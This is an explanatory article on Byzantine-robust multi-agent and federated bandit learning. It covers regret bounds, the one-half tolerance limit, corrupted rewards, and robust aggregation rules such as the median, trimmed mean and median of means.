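# Byzantine-robust distributed and federated bandit learning

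## Bandit problems, shared learning and dishonest agents

Byzantine-robust distributed bandit learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how agents facing the same choice problem can learn from one another's experience when some of them send false reports. An agent can be a program, a robot or a person. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. In the original problem, a gambler faces several slot machines that look alike but pay differently, and can learn how well each one pays only by playing it.

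*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) describes two applications. In the first, a search engine spreads its queries over many machines, and each machine decides which advertisement to show beside the results. The machines could tell each other which advertisements draw clicks, but occasionally one breaks down. In the second, people choose restaurants based on their own dinners and other people's reviews, some of which are spam. Both cases offer too many options for one agent to try them all, so agents have a reason to share what they learn, but sharing also exposes them to bad information.

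### The bandit model

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version of the problem, the stochastic bandit. An agent has K options, called arms. In each of T rounds, it pulls one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, unknown to the agent, and each pull draws from that distribution independently. The agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled.

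Suppose a website has two advertisements. Visitors click on A 60% of the time and on B 50% of the time (generous rates, but they keep the arithmetic easy). The mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and the difference between them, 0.1, is the gap, written Δ. A site that shows B to a million visitors loses 100,000 clicks compared with one that always shows A. A site that alternates between the two loses 50,000. This loss is the regret. If μ* is the mean of the best arm and μ(a_t) the mean of the arm pulled in round t, then

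R(T) = μ*·T − Σ μ(a_t),

which is the same as adding up, over all the worse arms, the gap times the number of pulls.

The site does not know at the start which advertisement is A. After ten showings of each, B will be ahead by luck about a quarter of the time. If the site then settled on B, it would lose a tenth of a click per visitor from then on. So the agent has to spend some rounds on exploration, pulling arms to learn about them, and the rest on exploitation, pulling the arm that looks best. Telling apart two arms with gap Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls, so halving the gap quadruples the exploration needed.

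### Two standard algorithms

Both algorithms use a confidence radius, a margin around an estimate that contains the true mean with high probability. After s pulls of an arm in a problem with T rounds, Slivkins uses the radius √(2 log T / s), with the natural logarithm. The average reward differs from the true mean by more than this radius with probability at most 2/T⁴. For a million rounds, the radius is about 0.53 after 100 pulls and 0.053 after 10,000.

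UCB, short for upper confidence bound, works as follows.

1. Pull every arm once.
2. In each later round, compute for every arm its average reward so far plus its confidence radius.
3. Pull the arm with the highest sum, and update its average and radius.

An arm can score high because it has given high rewards or because the agent has hardly tried it, and either is a good reason to pull it. Regret stays low because, as long as the margins hold, the best arm's score never drops below its true mean, while a worse arm's score is at most its own mean plus two radii. The agent therefore stops pulling a worse arm once two radii are smaller than the gap Δ, which happens after about 8 log T/Δ² pulls. With the two advertisements and a million visitors, the agent shows B roughly 11,000 times, for a regret of about 1,100 clicks, compared with 50,000 for alternating.

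Phased elimination reaches a similar result on a fixed timetable. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Bandit Learning*, state it this way.

1. Start phase l = 1 with all arms.
2. Pull each surviving arm a number of times of order 4^l log T.
3. Drop every arm whose average in the phase is more than 2^(−l) below the best average.
4. Go on to the next phase with the survivors.

The threshold halves with each phase, and each halving requires four times as many pulls. With a gap of 0.1, B should survive phase 3, where the threshold is 0.125, and drop out around phase 4, where it is 0.0625. The method suits groups because nothing observed during a phase changes the plan for that phase, so agents can split the pulls among themselves and report once, at the end of the phase.

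### What an agent loses alone

There are two ways to state the regret of a single agent, and papers on groups switch between them.

When the gaps are fixed, regret grows like K log T/Δ (more exactly, each worse arm contributes log T divided by its own gap). Any algorithm that does reasonably well on all problems must have regret that grows at least logarithmically. Slivkins gives Lai and Robbins's 1985 lower bound, whose constant is easy to compute for 0–1 rewards. For means of 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is about 4.9 log T, or 68 clicks over a million visitors. The UCB guarantee of 1,100 also grows logarithmically, but its constant is much larger.

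As a gap Δ shrinks towards zero, K log T/Δ grows without limit. This is misleading, because pulling an arm that is almost as good as the best adds almost no regret. The worst-case bound avoids this problem. For any cut-off ε, arms with gaps below ε add at most εT regret in total, and the others add at most order K log T/ε. Choosing ε to make these two amounts equal gives a regret of order √(KT log T), whatever the gaps are. No algorithm can guarantee better than order √(KT). The hardest problems have gaps near √(K/T), which are just too small to detect in T rounds but large enough to cause significant regret.

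Many applications have too many arms for even this to be useful, but the arms have features in common. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of d numbers (for a restaurant, these might be price, distance and noise), and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Pulling one arm then gives information about all the others, and the worst-case regret for a finite list of arms becomes √(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

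These rates are the solo baseline, the regret an honest agent would have if it ignored everyone else. Cooperation is worthwhile only if it brings regret below this baseline.

### What honest agents gain by sharing

Suppose M honest agents face the same K arms for T rounds each. Wang and colleagues point out that a single agent with MT rounds could imitate anything such a group does. The group's total regret is therefore at least of order √(MKT), and good protocols come close to this bound. If the agents worked separately, their total regret would be of order M√(KT). Sharing therefore cuts each agent's regret from order √(KT) to √(KT/M), a factor of √M. With 100 agents, 10 arms and a million rounds each, ignoring constants and logarithms, each agent's regret falls from about 3,160 to 316.

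With fixed gaps the saving is larger, close to a factor of M, because the group as a whole needs only about log(MT)/Δ² pulls to rule out a bad arm and the agents can divide these pulls among themselves. The saving is smaller in the worst case because the hardest gap depends on the amount of data. With M times the data, that gap is smaller by a factor of √M, so the agents still face arms whose difference is just too small to detect.

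The agents can achieve this with little communication. If every agent immediately sends every reward to all the others, the number of messages is of order M²T, or ten billion in the example. Wang and colleagues give a protocol based on phased elimination that sends only order M log(MK) numbers in total, however long the agents play. They also prove that the agents cannot manage with much less communication. If the agents send fewer numbers in total than some constant fraction of M, regret returns to order M√(KT).

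### Three ways to communicate

In the federated arrangement, a central server exchanges messages with agents called clients. *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) studies a typical case, in which clients explore the arms the server assigns and send back their estimates of the unknown weights. The server then combines the estimates and decides which arms to keep. *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin, 2022) uses the same arrangement for arms without features. The attacks in this work come from clients, and the server is honest.

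Agents can work without a server by exchanging messages with their neighbours on a network, as in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026). Each honest agent combines the messages it receives and draws its own conclusions, so an agent with three neighbours has less to gain from sharing than one with fifty. The harm from dishonest agents depends on their position in the network as well as their number. Even if only five of a hundred agents are dishonest, an honest agent with three of them among its five neighbours receives mostly false reports.

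Vial and colleagues use even smaller messages. An agent occasionally asks another, picked at random, for a recommendation and receives only the name of an arm, which takes ten bits when there are 1,000 arms. Each agent explores a small set of active arms and replaces a poor performer in that set when it receives a new recommendation. The best arm eventually spreads through the group, and if all H agents are honest, each has regret of order (K/H) log T/Δ instead of K log T/Δ. Because the messages contain no numbers to average, an agent has to protect itself by judging other agents on how well the arms they recommend perform.

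### Byzantine agents

The term comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Several generals of the Byzantine army surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed algorithm; the traitors "may do anything they wish", including telling different generals different things. Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. A lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander and "he told me to retreat" from the other lieutenant has no way of knowing which of them is lying. In general, if messages carry no signatures, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal. (The army was originally Albanian. In a later note Lamport recalled choosing that nationality so as not to offend any readers, until a colleague observed that there were Albanians outside Albania.)

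The two-thirds rule applies to reaching agreement, but bandit learners need low regret and do not strictly need agreement, so their limits are different. The definition of a Byzantine agent is the same in both settings. Such an agent may send any message at any time, may know everything about the system, including the algorithm and the honest agents' rewards, and may collude with other Byzantine agents. Vial and colleagues add the case of an agent that gives good advice until the others trust it and then abuses that trust. The definition also covers machines that are merely broken, since an algorithm that tolerates the worst possible messages also tolerates accidental ones. Such agents are also called malicious, adversarial and, in early work by Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005), dishonest. Only the honest agents' regret is counted, because no algorithm can guarantee anything about the others.

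Papers disagree about letters as well as names. Hu and colleagues write V for the number of agents, and Vial and colleagues write n for the honest ones and m for the malicious. A common set is:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M = H + B | all agents: H honest and B Byzantine |
| α | Byzantine fraction: B/M, or the share among one agent's neighbours where there is no server |
| f | the most Byzantine agents in any one group or neighbourhood |
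| K, T, d | arms, rounds, features |
| s | pulls of an arm per agent |
| Δ | gap between the best arm and another arm |
| C | corruption budget |

The last symbol, C, is the corruption budget. It applies to a different threat, in which the agents are honest but an attacker alters the rewards they see, as click fraud does to an advertiser. The budget limits the total alteration, which Hu and colleagues compute by adding up the largest change to any arm's reward for each agent in each round. Lowering A's rewards by 0.2 on average for one agent over 10,000 rounds, enough to make A look worse than B, would use about 2,000 of the budget.

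Hu and colleagues describe Byzantine agents as acting "as if they had an infinite corruption budget". That is true of their messages, but they cannot change what an honest agent observes for itself, so the honest agent can always ignore them and do as well as it would alone. An attacker who alters rewards removes that option, and in this respect is stronger than a Byzantine agent. Mitra and colleagues cite a proof that regret under such an attack is at least of order C, so learning is impossible if the budget grows in proportion to T. Corruption budgets therefore need different algorithms from those for Byzantine agents, where a server with an honest majority still receives genuine information in every round.

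### One false report in an average

The obvious way to combine reports is to average them, and Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits*, note that standard federated algorithms are vulnerable to attacks on even a small fraction of agents. Suppose nine honest agents report 0.6 for an arm and one Byzantine agent reports x:

average = (9 × 0.6 + x)/10 = 0.54 + x/10

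To make the average equal any number y, the Byzantine agent sends x = 10y − 5.4.

A server could reject reports outside the range from 0 to 1, since every reward lies in that range. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the Byzantine agent reports 0 for advertisement A and 1 for B, the averages become 0.54 and 0.55, and the server wrongly ranks B above A.

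## How many dishonest agents can be tolerated, and what they cost at best

Whether cooperation can beat learning alone depends mostly on the Byzantine fraction α. If half the agents are Byzantine, a server that has only the agents' reports cannot find the best arm. Below one half it can, but false reports still add regret of order α√T for each honest agent, and recruiting more agents does not reduce this added regret.

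### The one-half limit

Suppose 100 agents, 50 of them Byzantine, show the two advertisements to visitors and report the clicks to a server. Compare two worlds. In world 1, agents 1 to 50 are honest, and visitors click on A 60% of the time and on B 50% of the time. In world 2, agents 51 to 100 are honest, and the rates are swapped. In each world, the Byzantine agents make up clicks at the other world's rates.

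| | Agents 1–50 report | Agents 51–100 report | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A 60%, B 50% (true) | A 50%, B 60% (false) | A |
| World 2 | A 60%, B 50% (false) | A 50%, B 60% (true) | B |

The server receives the same reports with the same probabilities in both worlds, so whatever rule it follows, it chooses A equally often in both. If it chooses A for a share q of the visitors, it loses 0.1 × (1 − q) clicks per visitor in world 1 and 0.1 × q in world 2. These losses add up to 0.1, so in at least one world the server loses at least 50,000 clicks per million visitors, which is what it would lose by ignoring every report and alternating between the two advertisements. More agents or more rounds would not help. A record of each agent's past behaviour would not help either, because each half of the group is consistent with itself. A Byzantine majority can do at least as much damage,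 since its surplus members can send the same messages in both worlds.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, point out the same symmetry in the problem of using reports from millions of phones to learn which words people type.

The argument applies to a server, which pulls no arms itself. When half the agents are dishonest, an honest agent loses the benefit of pooled data, but it can still learn from its own rewards and reach the solo baseline.

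A learner's own rewards may serve as verified data that makes some of the pooled data usable again. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study estimation when most of the data may be false, so the data alone may not identify the right answer. They propose that the learner either output a short list of possible answers, roughly 1/(1 − α) of them if a fraction α of the data is false, or use a small amount of verified data to identify the right one. The learner can also combine these methods by making the list from the untrusted data and choosing from it with the verified data. However, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so the final choice was also inaccurate.

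A bandit agent's verified data are its own rewards. A list of two recommended arms doesn't help when there are only two arms, but when there are 1,000, it leaves the agent only two to compare. Agents that test recommended arms themselves can therefore sometimes benefit from a group with a dishonest majority.

### The cost below one half

In the simplest case, each agent shows one advertisement once and reports whether the visitor clicked, and 10% of the agents are Byzantine. The true click rate is either 50% or about 61%. If it is 50%, the Byzantine agents all report clicks, and the reported rate is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 = 55%. If it is about 61%, they all report no click, and the reported rate is 0.9 × 0.61 ≈ 55%. The server cannot tell the two cases apart, however many agents there are.

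Byzantine agents can do less damage when each agent pulls the arm many times. After 10,000 pulls, an honest agent's average lies very close to the true mean, so a report of 0 or 1 would be obviously false. To have any effect, false reports must fall within the normal spread of honest ones, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pulls. Mitra and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on regret.

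The proof uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It also measures how well anyone can tell them apart. If a fair coin toss decides which distribution a sample comes from, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + total variation)/2.

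The derivation goes as follows.

1. Take an arm whose rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. Its mean is μ in a low world and μ + δ in a high world. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of one honest agent's full record of T rewards in the two worlds. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of the evidence that separates two distributions, is Tδ²/2. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence, which here is δ√T/2.
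2. The server does not know who is honest. From each agent it receives a record drawn from P₁ (or P₂) with probability 1 − α, and a false record with probability α. In each world, the Byzantine agents send the records that would be more common in the other world, in just the proportions needed to fill the shortfall. In both worlds the server then sees the same mixture, (1 − α) × max(P₁, P₂).
3. The shortfall to fill is (1 − α) times the total variation, and the Byzantine agents supply a share α of the records. They have enough whenever the total variation is at most α/(1 − α).
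4. By step 1, this is true when δ = 2α/((1 − α)√T), which is at least 2α/√T.
5. Now add a second arm with mean μ + δ/2, about which every agent tells the truth. The second arm is best in the low world and the first arm in the high world, and a wrong choice costs δ/2 per round. The server pulls each arm equally often in both worlds, so its regrets in the two worlds add up to δT/2. In one of them, its regret is at least δT/4, and so at least α√T/2.

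This calculation does not depend on the number of agents, because reports from M agents are M independent draws from one mixture, which is the same in both worlds. The bound is also consistent with the one-half limit. At α = 1/2, α/(1 − α) equals 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so any two worlds can be indistinguishable.

Mitra and colleagues use a looser inequality in the last step and arrive at α√T/8. Their theorem states a constant greater than 1, which the proof does not support, but the growth with α and T is reliable. Their proof favors the server by letting it see rewards from every arm for every agent, far more than bandit feedback would provide. The Byzantine agents only have to know which world they are in, and do not need to know the honest reports or communicate with each other.

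Such an attack is inconspicuous. If α is 0.1 and each agent pulls the arm 10,000 times, the two means can be 0.5000 and 0.5028, slightly further apart than step 4 guarantees, because Pinsker's inequality is not exact. In the low world, honest averages scatter around 0.5000 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and false ones average about 0.514. In the high world, the false ones average about 0.489. The overall average is 0.5014 in both worlds. In the low world, about one honest agent in twelve reports 0.514 or more by chance, so a filter that discarded everything above that level would remove more honest reports than false ones.

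The resulting regret is small in absolute terms, about 7 units of reward over 10,000 rounds. But it grows with √T, as does the regret of an agent learning alone, so running for more rounds does not shrink it relative to that baseline.

### What the bound assumes

In this theorem each agent is Byzantine with probability α, independently of the others, so the actual number varies. This variation matters mainly in small groups. With α = 0.4, at least half the agents are Byzantine 37% of the time in a group of ten, against about 3% of the time in a group of 100. Part of the bound for a small group therefore comes from cases in which the server has no honest majority.

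The theorem also covers only methods in which the server gives every agent the same arm in each round, as all the algorithms that Mitra and colleagues propose do. This excludes methods that let an honest agent overrule the server based on its own rewards. Overruling protects the agent when half the group is Byzantine, but it helps much less when few agents are. In the two worlds of the proof, the distributions of an honest agent's own records differ by at most α/(1 − α) in total variation, or 0.11 when α = 0.1. After all T rounds, the agent could identify the right world at best about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The attack exploits differences that are too small for an agent to detect without the group's help.

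The theorem also leaves open how the cost depends on the number of features, d. Mitra and colleagues have an algorithm for linear bandits that, for any α below one half, gives each honest agent regret of order

(α + 1/√M) × √(dT),

up to logarithmic factors. The cost of the Byzantine agents is thus at most of order α√(dT), while the lower bound, whose proof uses two arms without features, is α√T. For 100 features the two differ by a factor of ten. Nobody reading these results can say whether a better algorithm would remove the √d or a better attack would justify it.

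Without a server, tolerance depends on the fraction of each agent's neighbours that are dishonest, and the known guarantees require a larger share of honest agents than with a server. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) proves that cooperation benefits the group as a whole when every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, of which at most f are dishonest.

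### When more agents stop helping

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, cooperation multiplies the solo baseline by α + 1/√M. The 1/√M term is the group's ordinary statistical error, which falls as the group grows, but the α term does not.

| Agents | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
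| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.101 | 0.301 |

The two terms are equal when M = 1/α². The factor is then 2α, and it can't fall below α however many agents are added, so adding more can at most halve the regret. The terms are equal at 10,000 agents if 1% are Byzantine, at 100 if 10% are, and at about 11 if 30% are.

For a group already at this size, removing dishonest agents helps far more than adding new ones. With 100 agents, ten of them Byzantine, the factor is 0.20. Enlarging the group to 10,000 with the same mix lowers the factor to 0.11, while expelling the ten Byzantine agents lowers it to about 0.105. Growth can even increase the factor if it raises the proportion of Byzantine agents. With 10,000 agents, 20% of them Byzantine, the factor is 0.21.

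The saving can be larger when the gaps are fixed. After each agent has pulled an arm s times, the Byzantine agents can hide a difference of order α/√s. A gap Δ therefore stays hidden until each agent has pulled the arm about α²/Δ² times, compared with about 1/Δ² for an agent alone. At α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, that is 100 pulls instead of 10,000. For a fixed α, adding agents does not remove this minimum, but it is a fraction α² of the pulls an agent would need alone, rather than a fraction α.

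These factors are a guide for small α and become too optimistic as α nears one half. For normally distributed rewards, the worst-case error that remains in a group of unlimited size is half the largest distance between two means that the Byzantine agents can make indistinguishable. As a multiple of the standard error of one agent's own average, this error is 0.14 at α = 0.1, 0.32 at 0.2, 0.57 at 0.3, 0.97 at 0.4 and 1.34 at 0.45. With 40% Byzantine agents, a group of any size can therefore be wrong by about as much as a single agent typically is by chance. A designer who expects α to be that high should not rely on the group, even though the formal limit is one half.

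### Why corrupted rewards cost more

The α√T regret from dishonest agents is small compared with what an attacker can cause by altering the rewards themselves. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give a short proof that regret is then at least of order C, the corruption budget, even if the agent knows C in advance. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two rewards, which uses about the whole budget. During those rounds the agent sees each arm give 1 half the time, so it cannot tell which is better. In at least one of the two possible arrangements of the arms, it therefore pulls the worse arm about C times or more, losing a reward of 1 each time.

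This is again a mirror argument, but here the agent cannot fall back on its own rewards.

Ordinary algorithms do considerably worse than this minimum. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) explain why in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. An algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data pulls a worse arm only about log T/Δ² times, so there are long periods in which it hardly tests that arm. If an attacker makes the best arm look bad early, the algorithm treats it as the worse one and may not return to it for a long time. For linear bandits, *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) shows how the minimum regret changes when the amount of corruption can depend on the arm the agent has chosen.

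A related attacker can alter each round's reward with probability η. Mitra and colleagues credit *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) with proving that regret is then at least of order ηT. Gupta and colleagues obtain a matching upper bound, apart from the usual solo regret, by observing that the attack amounts to shifting each arm's mean by up to η. Over a million rounds, with η and α both equal to 0.1, ηT is 100,000 and α√T is 100.

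A tenth of the data is false in both cases, yet the added regret is a thousand times larger in one than in the other. Mitra and colleagues attribute the difference to the genuine reports that reach the server in every round, but this is only part of the reason. The same agents also stay honest throughout, so an honest agent's record is entirely true and its average becomes more accurate with every pull. The Byzantine agents have to bring their own averages closer to it to avoid standing out. The regret they can add in round t is therefore of order α/√t, which sums to about 2α√T over T rounds.

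Suppose instead that the attacker replaces one reward in ten, at random, in every agent's record. Nine rewards in ten are still true in every round, but no agent has a clean record. As in the example with one pull per agent, the server cannot distinguish a click rate of 50% from one of 61%. More pulls or more agents don't help, because the averages converge to 55% in both cases. Learning therefore requires a majority of whole records to be true, not just a majority of rewards.

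Statisticians know this as the difference between corrupted samples and corrupted batches. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) describes both limits. If a fraction β of individual samples is false, no method can guarantee an error below β, even with unlimited data. If the samples arrive in batches of n and a fraction β of the batches is false, the limit falls to order β/√n. The lower bound, β/√(2n) for any number of batches, is from Qiao and Valiant. If 10% of batches are false and each has 10,000 samples, this bound is 0.0007, compared with 0.1 when 10% of individual samples are false. An agent's record is a batch, and the α√T bound is the equivalent limit for a learner that must act on its estimates every round.

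If a few machines are compromised or broken, the rest of the group can offset most of the damage. Cooperation offers no such protection when every machine is slightly unreliable in a way that an attacker can control, for example because click fraud reaches all of them.

### When the environment is adversarial too

The results so far assume that arms have fixed means, so honest agents' observations differ only by chance. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*. They study online optimisation, where each participant receives a new loss function every round, possibly chosen by an adversary. The group picks a decision w before seeing the losses. Each honest participant then adjusts w slightly to reduce its own loss and sends the result to a server, which combines the results using a robust aggregation rule. Regret is the difference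 between the honest participants' average loss and that of the best single decision in hindsight.

Without Byzantine participants, this method has regret of order √T or better. With them, Dong and colleagues prove an upper bound proportional to T for a broad class of aggregation rules, including the trimmed mean and the geometric median, and they give a three-participant example in which regret does grow in proportion to T. In every round, participant 1 has loss ½(w − 1)² and participant 2 has loss ½(w + 1)². Their average loss is lowest at w = 0, where it is ½. The group starts at w = 1. Participant 1 has zero loss there and reports 1. Participant 2 would have a lower loss at a smaller w, so it reports a value slightly below 1. Participant 3 is Byzantine and reports 1. The median of the three reports is 1, so the group stays at w = 1, with an average loss of 1 and a regret of T/2.

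The example concerns one class of algorithms, but a similar argument shows that no other algorithm can avoid the problem. Suppose instead that participant 2 is Byzantine and that participants 1 and 3 are honest, both with loss ½(w − 1)². The server receives the same messages, but the best decision is now w = 1. The safest choice is w = ½, which gives regret T/8 in either case. With fixed arms, honest reports converge on the true values, so the server can identify them. In the example, the two honest participants disagree permanently, and a Byzantine participant only has to side with one of them.

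Regret can be sublinear again if all honest losses come independently from the same distribution. Dong and colleagues obtain bounds of order √T, or log T with shrinking steps, if participants use momentum, basing each step on a running average of past gradients (the slopes of their losses) instead of the latest one alone. Like repeated pulls for a bandit agent, this averaging over time brings honest reports closer together and leaves less room for false ones. Without momentum, regret can grow linearly even when the losses come from one distribution. In simulations with 30 participants, five of them Byzantine, momentum gave sublinear regret on a regression task when everyone's data came from the same source. When the data differed between participants, momentum sometimes increased regret.

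These results are for online optimisation, where a participant learns the gradient of its loss at the chosen decision. They do not cover bandits, where an agent learns only the reward of the arm it pulled. The closest bandit result concerns a single learner with adversarial rewards that an attacker with a limited budget can also corrupt. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* proves that algorithms that do not know the budget fail to achieve sublinear regret in this setting, even when the budget grows more slowly than T.

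## Choosing a rule to combine numerical reports

Suppose nine agents each pull an arm with mean 0.6 a hundred times and report their average reward. Seven are honest, and chance scatters their reports around the true value:

0.53, 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.67

Suppose nine agents each report an estimate of an arm's mean reward to a server. Seven are honest, and their reports average 0.60. The other two are Byzantine and report 0, which lowers the average of all nine to 4.2/9, or about 0.47. A second arm with a mean reward of 0.5, which all nine agents report truthfully, now looks better. A report moves the average more the further it lies from the others, so the server needs a rule that limits this influence.

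### Median, trimmed mean and median of means

The median is the middle report, here the fifth of nine, 0.58.

The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest reports and averages the rest, where f is the number of Byzantine agents the server wants to tolerate. With f = 2, it drops both zeros, but also 0.64 and 0.67, because the server doesn't know which end contains the false reports. The remaining five average 0.578. A false report can survive trimming only if it is within the range of the honest reports, since one that exceeded them all would be among the f largest. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) shows that if the honest average is off by V and the furthest honest report by U, the trimmed mean is off by at most (HV + 3fU)/(M − 2f). In the example, V is 0 and U is 0.07, so the bound is 0.084, while the actual error is 0.022.

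For the median of means, the server randomly splits the agents into groups, averages the reports in each group and takes the median of those averages. One false report can corrupt its group's average, so the server needs at least five groups to tolerate two Byzantine agents. With three groups of three, the two Byzantine agents land in different groups three times out of four, and the result can then be 0.39, which is worse than the plain average. With four pairs and one agent alone, a typical result is 0.57.

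The Byzantine agents could also have told a smaller lie:

| Rule | Two agents report 0 | Two agents report 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Median | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Median of means, five groups (typical result) | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The median and the trimmed mean each give the same answer in both columns, because a report below all the honest ones has the same effect on them however low it is. For the median of means, the size of a lie can matter slightly, because the server first averages the false report with an honest one. All three rules prevent the damage from a large lie but not the smaller error that a careful one causes.

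### How accurate a rule can be

The standard error rates come from Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Their subject is machines that train a model together, but they derive their lower bound from the problem of estimating a mean, so it applies to an arm as well. If each agent averages s pulls, no rule can guarantee an error below order

α/√s + 1/√(sM),

in multiples of the standard deviation of a single reward. The trimmed mean achieves this up to logarithmic factors, provided the share it trims from each end is at least α and not many times larger.

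The second term is the usual statistical error of sM pooled rewards. The first term does not shrink as agents are added. Suppose the rule is the median and 10 of every 100 agents falsely report 0. Of the 50 reports below the median, 10 are false, so only 40 of the 90 honest reports are below it. The median therefore falls at about the 44th percentile of the honest reports instead of the 50th. Adding agents reduces the random error around that percentile but does not remove the shift. More pulls per agent reduce the error from this shift because they bring the honest reports closer together.

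For normally distributed reports, the 44th percentile is 0.14 times one agent's standard error below the middle, which is the limit for any rule in a very large group. The median pays for this protection when everyone is honest. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which considers networks of monitors that may be compromised, gives its variance as π/2 times that of the mean, so it needs 57% more pulls for the same accuracy. Trimming is a compromise between the two. For a very large group with normally distributed reports, the figures are:

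| Rule | Extra pulls if all are honest | Worst shift, α = 0.1 | Worst shift, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | unlimited | unlimited |
| Trim 10% from each end | 6% | 0.21 | unlimited |
| Trim 20% from each end | 14% | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Median | 57% | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The median also does poorly when rewards are skewed. Suppose visitors click on one advertisement 0.6% of the time and another 0.3%, and every agent shows each of them 100 times. About 55% of agents see no click on the first and 74% see none on the second. Both medians are 0, so the server cannot tell the advertisements apart, even with a million agents who are all honest. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 10% of reports gives 0.47% and 0.20%, both too low but in the right order. Yin and colleagues show that skew adds an error of order 1/s to the median. This error is negligible once s is at least about as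 large as M, so it matters most for large groups early on, when each agent has made few pulls.

Grouping reduces the skew. With g agents per group, each average rests on gs pulls and the extra error falls to order 1/(gs). But each Byzantine agent now spoils g agents' worth of data, which raises the first term from α/√s to α√g/√s. If the groups are as large as α allows, about 1/α agents each, this becomes √(α/s), the rate that Yin and colleagues quote for an earlier method based on grouping. Medians of means therefore suit small α and heavily skewed rewards. (Demirel and colleagues use them in their federated bandit.)

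In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, 40 machines learned to recognise handwritten digits, but 5% of them trained on reversed labels, with 0 marked as 9, 1 as 8 and so on. These machines sent no extreme values, but they still reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% when the reports were averaged. Accuracy fell only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

### Why the confidence radius must be wider

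A bandit algorithm drops an arm when its estimate falls too far behind, and the usual confidence radius accounts only for random error. Suppose 10,000 agents, 20% of them Byzantine, pull each of two arms 100 times. The true means are 0.51 and 0.49. With a million pooled rewards per arm, the usual radius is about 0.005, and the server drops an arm that trails by more than two radii, or 0.0105. The Byzantine agents report 0 for the better arm and 1 for the other. The median report is then about 0.49 for the better arm and 0.51 for the other, so the server permanently drops the better arm. Over a million rounds, each honest agent loses 20,000 units of reward.

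To prevent this, the radius has to include the worst shift the Byzantine agents can cause. That shift is 0.32 times the standard error of 0.05, or 0.016, which makes the radius 0.021. Neither arm now trails by two radii, so the server keeps both until further pulls have narrowed the spread of honest reports. The server can drop the worse arm after about 1,800 pulls per agent, even if the Byzantine agents send the most damaging false reports. An agent working alone would need about 1.1 million pulls to drop it by the same test.

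A radius can also be too wide. If the designer had allowed for 40% Byzantine agents instead of 20%, the server might need about 11,500 pulls per agent, more than six times as many, and half of them would go to the worse arm. Mitra and colleagues describe the dangers of both too narrow and too wide a radius, and widen the radius of their linear bandit accordingly.

### What happens if α is wrong

The server can compute a median without knowing α, but it needs an upper bound on α to set the radius. Most Byzantine bandit algorithms, including that of Hu and colleagues, therefore take α as given. Jadbabaie and colleagues' algorithm does not use α, but its regret is of order T^(3/4) rather than √T.

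Underestimating α is the more dangerous mistake. If 20 of 100 agents are Byzantine and the server trims ten reports from each end, ten false ones survive and can move the result as far as they like. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that a rule built to tolerate a certain number of Byzantine agents may fail completely with even one more. They also work out the cost of overestimating. Their measure, κ, is the squared error of the result divided by the mean squared distance of the honest reports from their own average. If the server prepares for f̂ Byzantine agents and there are really f, no rule can guarantee a κ below

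f̂/(M − f − f̂).

With 10 Byzantine agents among 100, this is 0.13 if the server is configured for 10, 0.29 if for 20 and 0.80 if for 40.

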